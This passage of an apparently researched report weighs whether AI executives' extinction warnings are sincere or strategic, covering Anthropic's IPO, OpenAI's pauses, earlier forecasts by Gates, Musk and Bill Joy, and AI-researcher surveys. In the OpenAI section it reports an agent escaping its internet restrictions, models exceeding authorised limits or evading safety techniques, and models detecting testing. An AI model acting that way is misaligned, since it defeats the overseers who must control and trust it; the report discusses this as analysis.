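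Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk posted "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk then repeated his claim that human-level AI was a greater risk than nuclear weapons.

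In these endorsements, Altman made a promise about evaluators that was specific enough for outsiders to check, while Musk promised nothing. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out.

Musk also had a large commercial connection to the man he was praising. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Musk's company SpaceXAI, in deals made or amended between May and October and running into 2029 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). From December the payments would be about $3.1 billion a month. It isn't clear which way this would have biased him. He had reason to stay on good terms with a huge customer, but a real slowdown might reduce how much computing power that customer needed.

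President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express noted that the economist George Stigler had answered that question half a century earlier with his theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* also saw the proposal as strategic, but as a national effort to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

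### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's conduct is firmer evidence than Altman's post. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already halted some training over the summer while they investigated what their models had done. But Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

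Shelving a flagship product in the middle of a race is expensive, so OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of sincerity than any essay. But a company could pause without believing that AI may cause extinction. If its agents have broken into another firm, it has ordinary reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits, angry customers and damage to a possible stock-market listing. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders took the danger of further incidents seriously, though they are weaker evidence that those leaders think AI may kill everyone.

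### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and its prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

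In Anthropic's prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This is less of a statement against interest than it looks, because American companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and a company that leaves one out may be sued if the risk comes true. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common in such filings (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

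The length of a company's risk section is an especially poor measure of fear. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. The second-longest, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for predicting catastrophe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly routine, and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, this counts against the explanation that the warnings are marketing, because a company using danger to sell shares would put it at the front of the prospectus, and Anthropic apparently kept most of it among the legal warnings. However,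 the founders did link AI's danger to its power in their letter to shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as implying that Anthropic will admit evaluators but won't slow down alone, and that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei had worried in September about the speed of that same process. The prospectus is consistent with what he wrote then if he wants a limit on everyone, but nothing in it suggests that he would accept a large commercial loss to set an example.

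### The listing and the share prices

AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, The Intercept). Under the marketing explanation, they should have risen, but share prices move for many reasons, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time. A proper test would compare AI companies' shares with the rest of the market in the hours after each of several warnings.

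Later changes in Anthropic's expected value seem to have had more to do with its finances and the stock market than with warnings of catastrophe. Prospective investors thought it worth up to $2 trillion in early October, after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. They lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after hearing about the company's finances, and lowered it again when the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

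Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for a stock-market debut (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026)). The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, to $97.17. The warnings about existential risks evidently did not put investors off. Investors may have taken the danger as proof that the technology was powerful, skipped the warnings, or decided that they made no difference to the price. OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

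That last attitude is quite rational, which makes investments a bad guide to beliefs about extinction. Mowshowitz pointed out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of cash. An investor who sees a 20 per cent chance of extinction and an 80 per cent chance of enormous profits should buy the shares, because money is useful to him only if he survives.

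For the same reason, the founders' own holdings are weak evidence of whether they mean what they say about AI. They sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), worth just under $2 billion at the offer price. Their remaining stake was worth roughly $150 billion. They evidently expect Anthropic to do well if the world survives, which was not in dispute.

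The voting rights may prove more useful. Mowshowitz explained that Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. If Anthropic fails to slow down when its own evidence shows it should, the founders will find it hard to blame the new shareholders.

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work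 and probably an agreement with China, and that companies should pause research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted his optimism more than he argued for it. Both men think Amodei is understating the danger, whereas critics who call such warnings advertising usually accuse the speakers of exaggerating it.

### The case for marketing and strategy

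Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the marketing argument. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks can be real and the speakers honest. But he argues that companies that have absorbed so much money need people to believe in an astonishing product, and that "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". His argument is close to Vinsel's. Because it is about what the warnings do, evidence that the speakers are sincere can't refute it.

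If warnings about AI are a sales tactic, that should show in how companies advertise. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the examples he gives are domestic, with people using AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or compose a eulogy. When companies pay for airtime, they seem to sell convenience. Fear might still work on investors, who are buying a share of future profits rather than help with everyday tasks, but nobody appears to have tested that.

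Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, makes a strong version of the strategy argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to enormous future dangers, so that present ones look small and only the technology's makers seem able to control it. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down its catastrophes. In 2023, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's words within months of its release and praised the industry's voluntary rules.

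The timing is suggestive, but some of Kayser-Bril's details don't hold up. He writes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium abided by it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but Altman and Amodei, who ran the laboratories with the most work to pause, never signed the letter. He also claims that Musk successfully used the hyperloop, an imagined system of passenger capsules, to derail California's high-speed railway, but the state began building the railway in 2015, two years after Musk announced the hyperloop. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives coordinated, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

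What OpenAI said to officials in private is better evidence of strategy. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to class its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties under the AI Act. Altman was touring the world calling for regulation when the report appeared. This is an example of the quiet lobbying against strict rules listed in the table above, although a person can want rules for future superintelligence and still think that a particular law for today's products is badly drafted.

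Lennard thinks the argument about motives wastes time. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the known harms of AI, and in September it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The Hugging Face attack and the resignation, which also came that summer, could also explain the timing. Whether such talk distracts people is a separate question, and the headline experiments described earlier are evidence against the simplest version of that claim.

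### When belief and interest point the same way

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was preparing its share sale and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also found the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank regulators weak, because governments can punish a bank.

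A limit on everyone's progress tends to suit whoever is ahead. It would also save the companies a lot of money on computing, which is one reason antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to such limits. Delaying the share sale would have been a costly signal of sincerity, but Amodei did not delay it.

The usual reply is that Amodei did not adopt these views when they became profitable. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, which discusses another of Amodei's policy essays, Ojha observes that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. Ojha describes him as "selling rocket fuel while begging for a fire code". This consistency is decent evidence against the claim that a speaker invented a danger to protect a lead, but weaker evidence against the idea that people hold on to beliefs longer when they profit from them.

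People's beliefs about AI might match their interests for two reasons, even if nobody is lying. First, those who expect AI to be immensely powerful are the most likely to found AI companies, so the people who run them will tend to expect both great profits and great dangers. Second, once they have companies, they have a strong incentive to favour the view that careful people should build AI quickly. Someone could sincerely fear extinction and still be fooling himself about whether his own laboratory makes it less likely. Amodei's critics mostly doubt that his laboratory reduces the risk, so evidence that he is frightened doesn't answer them.

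Some readers thought it was worse if the speakers were sincere. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's reply with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a company's staff really think their work has a sizeable chance of killing everyone, the public may reasonably ask why they are allowed to continue. The staff may answer that someone else would do it, but people seldom accept that answer from other dangerous industries.

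### Sincerity and truth

Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is good evidence that he believes his warning. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false. Two days after his thread appeared, a journalist at Fortune (2026) complained that readers needed more information, and "receipts", before they could judge it.

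Listeners may doubt a researcher's report about unreleased models because he might be lying, might have misunderstood what he saw, or might have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Evidence that Coxon is sincere addresses only the first of these doubts. It helps most with claims about things he witnessed, such as his report that models now detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". It helps less with his forecast for the end of the decade, because an honest insider can be as wrong about the future as anyone else.

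His colleagues' agreement has the same limit. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company, read much of the same research and talk to one another, so their opinions are not independent. They may agree for a good reason or because of a shared mistake.

An insincere warning can still be true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire and may exaggerate the danger, but its motives don't affect how many houses burn down. Similarly, proof that Altman never believed the extinction statement wouldn't make Hinton's and Bengio's reasons for signing it any better or worse.

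## How earlier warnings turned out

Readers can judge how good wealthy technologists' judgement has been by comparing their claims about disease, population and the climate with events or well-established science. Nobody can yet check a prediction that AI will end civilisation against events.

### Gates and the next epidemic

On 18 March 2015, as the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was fading, Gates told the TED conference in Vancouver that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it was "most likely to be a highly infectious virus rather than a war" (Gates 2015, *The next outbreak?*). He ranked the two dangers without saying how likely either was. He came closer to a forecast in *The Next Epidemic* (Gates 2015), a longer version of an article for *The New England Journal of Medicine*, where he saw a "significant chance" of an epidemic substantially more infectious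 than Ebola within 20 years.

| What Gates said in March 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A virus is likelier than a war to kill more than 10 million people | Countries reported about 7 million Covid-19 deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone |
| People might spread it while well enough to board a plane | People did spread Covid-19 before they had symptoms |
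| Flu was the likeliest known cause, though a new pathogen was possible | The cause was a new coronavirus, related to the SARS virus he gave as an example |
| Advances in biology should greatly speed up vaccines | Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome |

That is a good record, although the first row depends on using excess deaths rather than reported deaths. Before Covid-19 appeared, Gates also corrected his emphasis on flu. In the *Shattuck Lecture Innovation for Pandemics* (Gates Foundation, 2018), he said the next threat would more than likely be an unknown pathogen.

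However, epidemiologists had been giving the same warning for years. In 2005 Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota wrote in the same medical journal that the world was badly short of vaccine capacity and medical supplies. He told CIDRAP News (*Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic*, 2005) that experts largely agreed a pandemic would come, and that there was "no debate" about the shortages of vaccine capacity and ventilators. He estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 could kill 180 million to 360 million people. He feared the H5N1 bird flu, but it hasn't caused a pandemic. In *Coronavirus* (2020), Osterholm reminded *Foreign Affairs* readers of another essay he had published there in 2005, which imagined a later inquiry into how well leaders had prepared when they had clear warning.

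A WHO review committee reached much the same conclusion in its 2011 report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. According to a summary by ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, the committee found the world "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic". Gates's article linked to the report, so he did not hide that he was drawing on specialists' work. He added a vivid comparison with military planning and lent his name to the warning.

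Bill Gates's name got his TED talk some coverage. KFF's *In 2 Op-Eds And TED Talk, Bill Gates Outlines Steps* (2015) listed reports by the BBC and The Hill, among others. In Fortune's *Bill Gates on a global epidemic* (2015), Lashinsky presented the talk as a warning about flu, noted Gates's pink sweater and said Gates would probably be remembered more for his philanthropy than for Microsoft. Five years later, the BBC judged in *How Bill Gates became the voodoo doll of Covid conspiracies* that the warning had "largely" gone unheeded.

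### What governments did

Gates asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical workers who could deploy with military help, regular simulations and more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Governments did a little of this. WHO set up an emergencies programme in 2016. A United Nations (UN) panel on the Ebola epidemic wanted a high-level council on health crises, but the result in 2018 was a board to monitor preparedness.

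The fullest account is the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), which reviewed the response to the pandemic for WHO's member states. It counted 16 reports by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 flu pandemic, and found that governments had never carried out most of the recommendations. Money was one obstacle, although the sums were modest. A 2016 commission had proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year. That would total less than $400 billion over the rest of the century, compared with possible losses of more than $6 trillion.

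The new monitoring board had said much the same in September 2019, a few months before the pandemic. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019), the board's first report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and found that governments had followed many earlier recommendations poorly or not at all. The National Academy of Medicine quoted Gro Harlem Brundtland, who co-led the board, blaming world leaders for "a cycle of panic and neglect". Neither the billionaire nor the specialist committees had got governments to act on the scale they wanted.

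It is less certain that preparation would have worked as well as Gates promised. He ended his talk by saying that the world could be ready for the next epidemic if it started at once. But the Independent Panel found that countries' preparedness scores did not predict how well they coped with Covid-19. The United States had the highest overall score on one index and suffered badly. The panel thought the scores missed political leadership and trust in government, which funding for laboratories does not provide.

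Progress since the pandemic has also been slow. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who led the panel, found in *No Time to Gamble* (2024) that weak leadership and quarrels between countries had held up its reforms. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) welcomed as an improvement on a 2023 UN declaration that the panel considered too timid. A year later, The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* (2026) still called on leaders to agree on a single system for monitoring outbreaks. It also called pandemics an existential risk. Covid-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, so specialists can use that term as loosely as billionaires do.

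### The warning as evidence of guilt

When the pandemic came, some people concluded that Gates had known about it because he had planned it. The Week's *Bill Gates is most popular target for COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2020) reported that posts making this claim usually pointed to the 2015 talk. *The New York Times* and the analytics company Zignal Labs counted 1.2 million mentions of theories linking him to the virus on television and social media between February and April 2020, a third more than for theories about 5G phone masts. The count doesn't measure how many people believed the theories, and some mentions could presumably have come from people debunking them.

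In a poll by Yahoo News and YouGov, more than a quarter of Americans, and 44 per cent of Republicans, thought Gates wanted to use a Covid-19 vaccine to put microchips under people's skin. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski told the BBC that people had picked on Gates simply because he was rich and famous, as they had earlier picked on George Soros and the Rockefellers. The microchip story may also have drawn on real research, which the Gates Foundation funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on storing a patient's vaccination history in an invisible dye under the skin.

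By 2022 Gates was telling interviewers that strangers yelled at him in public (Fortune, 2022). Osterholm had predicted a pandemic ten years earlier but, unlike Gates, did not become the target of a worldwide conspiracy theory. A billionaire's fame can therefore make a correct warning harder to act on once the crisis arrives. Gates worried that people who believed the theories about him would refuse the vaccine.

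### Musk's forecast of April 2020

During the same pandemic, on 19 March 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that, on current trends, there would be "probably close to zero new cases in US too by end of April". At the end of April the United States was recording more than 25,000 new cases a day.

The word "too" suggests that he mistakenly expected the United States to follow China's course. China had just reported its first day without a new locally acquired infection, but it had achieved this by confining tens of millions of people to their homes. In the United States, confirmed cases were doubling every two or three days. Three days earlier, researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody took precautions.

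Specialists made large errors that week too. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich, who study forecasting, asked a group of infectious disease modellers how many confirmed cases the country would have by 29 March. The group's typical answer was roughly 20,000, and the true figure was more than 120,000. The modellers still expected rapid growth, though they underestimated it, whereas Musk expected the epidemic to vanish. He was playing down the danger, so anyone who assumed that he always exaggerates risks would have misjudged this prediction.

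Musk's bad forecast shows that he will state a confident view on a subject he hasn't studied, even when published research points the other way. One bad forecast doesn't show that his others are bad, and running a car company did little to prepare him for epidemiology.

### Falling birth rates and "population collapse"

Musk has warned about falling birth rates since at least July 2017, when he wrote that the world's population was "accelerating towards collapse". In August 2022 he called population collapse due to low birth rates "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", though he added that he thought warming was a major risk too. By then he had more than 100 million Twitter followers, and news organisations including CNN asked demographers about the claim.

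The first part of the claim, that fertility has fallen, is beyond dispute. According to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and 2.25 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without immigration, and more than half of all countries were below that level in 2024. South Korea's rate in 2023 was 0.72.

If fertility stays at f births per woman, each generation is roughly f ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before. For South Korea that is 0.72 ÷ 2.1, or about a third. After two generations, there would be roughly one grandchild for every nine people in the grandparents' generation. Musk did a similar sum for China in 2022 and said the country would lose about 40 per cent of its people every generation. That is about right for the number of births if the rate never recovers, though it would take decades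 for the whole population to start shrinking that fast.

The UN's projections don't show the world population collapsing this century. The UN expected it to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to about 10.2 billion in 2100. Growth continues for so long because past high birth rates have left many young people who have yet to have children. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN's Population Division, told CNN that Musk was better off making cars than predicting population. Some countries may still shrink drastically. The UN projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

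The UN could be wrong, and its recent revisions have moved closer to Musk's view. In 2017 it projected 11.2 billion people in 2100, but by 2024 it had lowered that figure by a billion. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle published a lower projection in *The Lancet* in 2020, with a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 and 8.8 billion in 2100. That fall of about 9 per cent in 36 years would strain pension systems and close schools, but it would not come close to ending civilisation.

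The best case for Musk's view concerns the period after 2100. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that if birth rates stay below replacement everywhere, world population will keep falling for centuries, and that this would be bad for human progress. At 1.6 children per woman, for example, births would drop by more than 90 per cent in ten generations. They take the problem more seriously than Chamie does, but the decline they describe is slow and begins decades from now. Musk's foundation gave $10 million to the research group that Spears leads at the University of Texas, Bloomberg reported in 2023.

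Whether low fertility is a bigger danger to civilisation than warming therefore depends on the period considered and on birth rates after everyone now alive is dead. Nobody knows how to forecast fertility 200 years ahead. Japan offers the longest test so far. Its population has been falling for about 15 years and its institutions work well by most standards, but it has lost only a few per cent of its people, so the most serious problems may be still to come. Musk has good evidence that birth rates are falling, but very little that this is a bigger danger than warming.

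### A billionaire who played a danger down

On 28 October 2025, shortly before a UN climate summit in Brazil, Gates (2025) argued in *Three tough truths about climate* that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He rejected the "doomsday view" that it will soon "decimate civilization".

Gates responded to fears for civilisation by denying that climate change threatens humanity's existence. This doesn't address those fears, because humanity could easily survive a climate disaster that brought down many governments. His next claim, that people will be able to "live and thrive in most places on Earth", comes closer to addressing them.

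The rest of the memo is mostly about how to spend money. Gates expected warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100, well above the goal of 1.5°C, but noted that the International Energy Agency's forecast of emissions in 2040 had fallen within a decade from 50 billion tons a year to 30 billion. Rich countries were cutting aid, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, faced a 25 per cent drop in funds. He cited University of Chicago research in which expected economic growth in poor countries cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He concluded from this that health and farming deserved more of the money. He also wanted to keep paying for clean technology, in which he has invested billions.

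Most headlines about Bill Gates's climate memo focused on its tone. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Rejects ‘Doomsday’ View of Climate Change in Memo* (2025) was accurate, while *Bill Gates soft-pedals on climate in new memo* (Aton, 2025) stressed a retreat. ThePrint reported that Gates had given up his own "long-standing" doomsday view, though in the memo he attributes that view to other people. Dawn noted that the world was far off course for the Paris goal. President Trump went furthest, claiming Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about what Trump called the climate change hoax. But Gates wrote in the memo that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented is "hugely beneficial".

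Within days the memo had "ignited a firestorm", as Worland (2025) put it in *Time*. Gates had expected a controversy, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by PBS. The AP disclosed that his foundation pays for some of the AP's coverage of health and development in Africa.

Climate scientists disagreed more about Gates's memo than about the science. The geographer Mike Hulme welcomed it. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025) restated its first point as the view that warming is a real risk but "not existential", and said he had been making similar arguments since 2008. The climatologist Michael Mann replied that nothing threatened developing countries more than the climate crisis, so Gates had it backwards. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health at the University of Washington, agreed with Gates that the UN talks should concentrate on human welfare. But she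 thought he was assuming clean technology would spread faster while everything else stayed the same, which she considered unlikely.

Gates was close to the mainstream on extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, doesn't predict that warming will wipe out humanity. But in *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had studied the worst outcomes too little to rule out a collapse of society. Gates's confidence about civilisation is therefore less well supported than his confidence about human survival.

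The memo also shows that newspapers amplify billionaires' views even when they aren't raising an alarm. Hulme had said much the same for 17 years without causing an uproar, but the view became big news once Gates expressed it.

### Bill Joy's three technologies

The closest forerunner of today's AI warnings is Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, who had grown rich as a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He wrote that the world was approaching "the further perfection of extreme evil". He feared these technologies more than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and because a small group could use them without rare materials or large factories.

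Joy drew partly on forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. He had doubted that computers would become fast enough, until progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 they could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* both reported on the essay, largely because Joy, as a founder of Sun, was an unlikely person to ask engineers to stop.

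John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technologies forward while leaving out the people who would resist, regulate and redirect them. Their example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until consumers in Europe objected. They also thought Joy treated designs on paper, especially in nanotechnology, as if the machines nearly existed.

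After more than a quarter of a century, the three technologies have fared differently:

- **Nanotechnology:** Joy's fear of tiny robots that copy themselves out of control has come to nothing so far. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that such machines were physically impossible. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign in 2004 that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future.
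- **Genetics:** The ability Joy feared has partly arrived. Scientists built a poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002 and recreated the 1918 flu virus in 2005. Nobody is known to have started a pandemic with an engineered virus.
- **Robotics:** His date of 2030 hasn't passed, and specialists still disagree about machines that could escape human control.

Brown and Duguid were closer to right about nanotechnology. They were also right that societies respond to dangers, since companies that make DNA to order now commonly screen for dangerous sequences. But societies may not respond in time. Governments received 16 reports on pandemics between 2009 and 2020 and did not act on most of the advice.

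### Fame and accuracy

Cases like these can't show whether famous people are worse forecasters in general, because anyone can pick cases that suit an argument. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much larger sample for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades, they gave him roughly 82,000 probability estimates. They typically put a percentage on each of three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

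Tetlock scored them partly on *calibration*, or how well a forecaster's percentages match what happens. If someone gives a probability p to n events and a share o of them occur, then

calibration error = [n₁(p₁ − o₁)² + n₂(p₂ − o₂)² + …] ÷ N

where N is the total number of forecasts. Suppose a pundit gives 90 per cent to 100 events, and 60 of them happen. The error is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. A colleague who said 60 per cent each time would have an error of zero. That colleague might still be useless at telling one event from another, so Tetlock also measured whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the things that happened.

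The experts as a group did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock connected this with how the experts thought. Hedgehogs, his name for people who explained everything with one big idea, forecast worse than foxes, who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds. Hedgehogs are also more appealing television guests because they are sure of themselves and don't qualify their answers with exceptions.

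This correlation doesn't show that fame harms judgement, since reporters may prefer confident people. The experts were also political and economic commentators, and the questions mostly concerned the next few years. Musk and Gates may be better or worse forecasters than they were, because a billionaire can hire the best advisers but may also hear fewer people tell him that he is wrong. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that someone whom journalists often quote must have earned the attention by being right.

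### Why people remember the hits

Gates's pandemic talk is the best known of these predictions, and it became so after it came true. An undated copy of the talk's web page shows 3.3 million views, while the BBC put the figure at more than 64 million in 2020. The two counts may not cover the same websites, but a twentyfold gap is hard to explain unless most viewers arrived during the pandemic. The pandemic also gave the World Economic Forum (2020) a reason to retell the talk in March 2020, beginning with the line about microbes.

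Gates has also made bad predictions, including one that few people mention. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2004, he said that the problem of spam email would be solved within two years.

Earlier warnings can look more accurate than they were because of *selection bias*, which arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the ones they don't. Suppose famous people issue 1,000 warnings, and 50 come true. If journalists later retell 80 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures, the public will hear of 40 successes and 19 failures. The warnings will seem to have been right about two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one in 20.

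The bias towards remembering dramatic successes can also reward poor judgement. In a 2010 study, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined economic forecasts that *The Wall Street Journal* had collected from professional forecasters. Those who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. They made bold predictions so often that a few were bound to come true.

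Critics of the warnings also draw on a biased sample. They often cite disasters that never happened, but some of these may have been averted because people listened. Programmers spent years fixing software before 1 January 2000, when many computers might have misread the date, so the fact that there were few serious failures that night is poor evidence that the warnings were foolish.

The record of warnings about human extinction can be biased in only one direction, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct one. Every such warning that people can review has either failed to come true or is still open. People would see the same record whether the danger had been tiny or they had been lucky, so it is much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

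## What specialists and published evidence say

There have been no AI catastrophes to check Musk's odds against, so the best evidence is the judgement of people who study AI, plus published research and recent incidents that bear on whether AI could escape control. Musk put the chance of annihilation within five to ten years at 10 to 20 per cent, and his warning is the easiest to compare with this evidence because it has both a figure and a deadline. Amodei gave no odds in his January essay, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* attributes to him a range of 10 to 25 per cent for a civilisational catastrophe. The extinction statement that Gates and Altman signed gives no figure.

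### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The main question about disaster was how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent.

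Newspapers reported this as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That wording leaves out disempowerment, and some respondents may have been thinking of a world where machines are in charge but people are still alive.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five big AI conferences or in one journal. It got 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

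| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group in the middle changes its mind. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, though probably not twice as worried.

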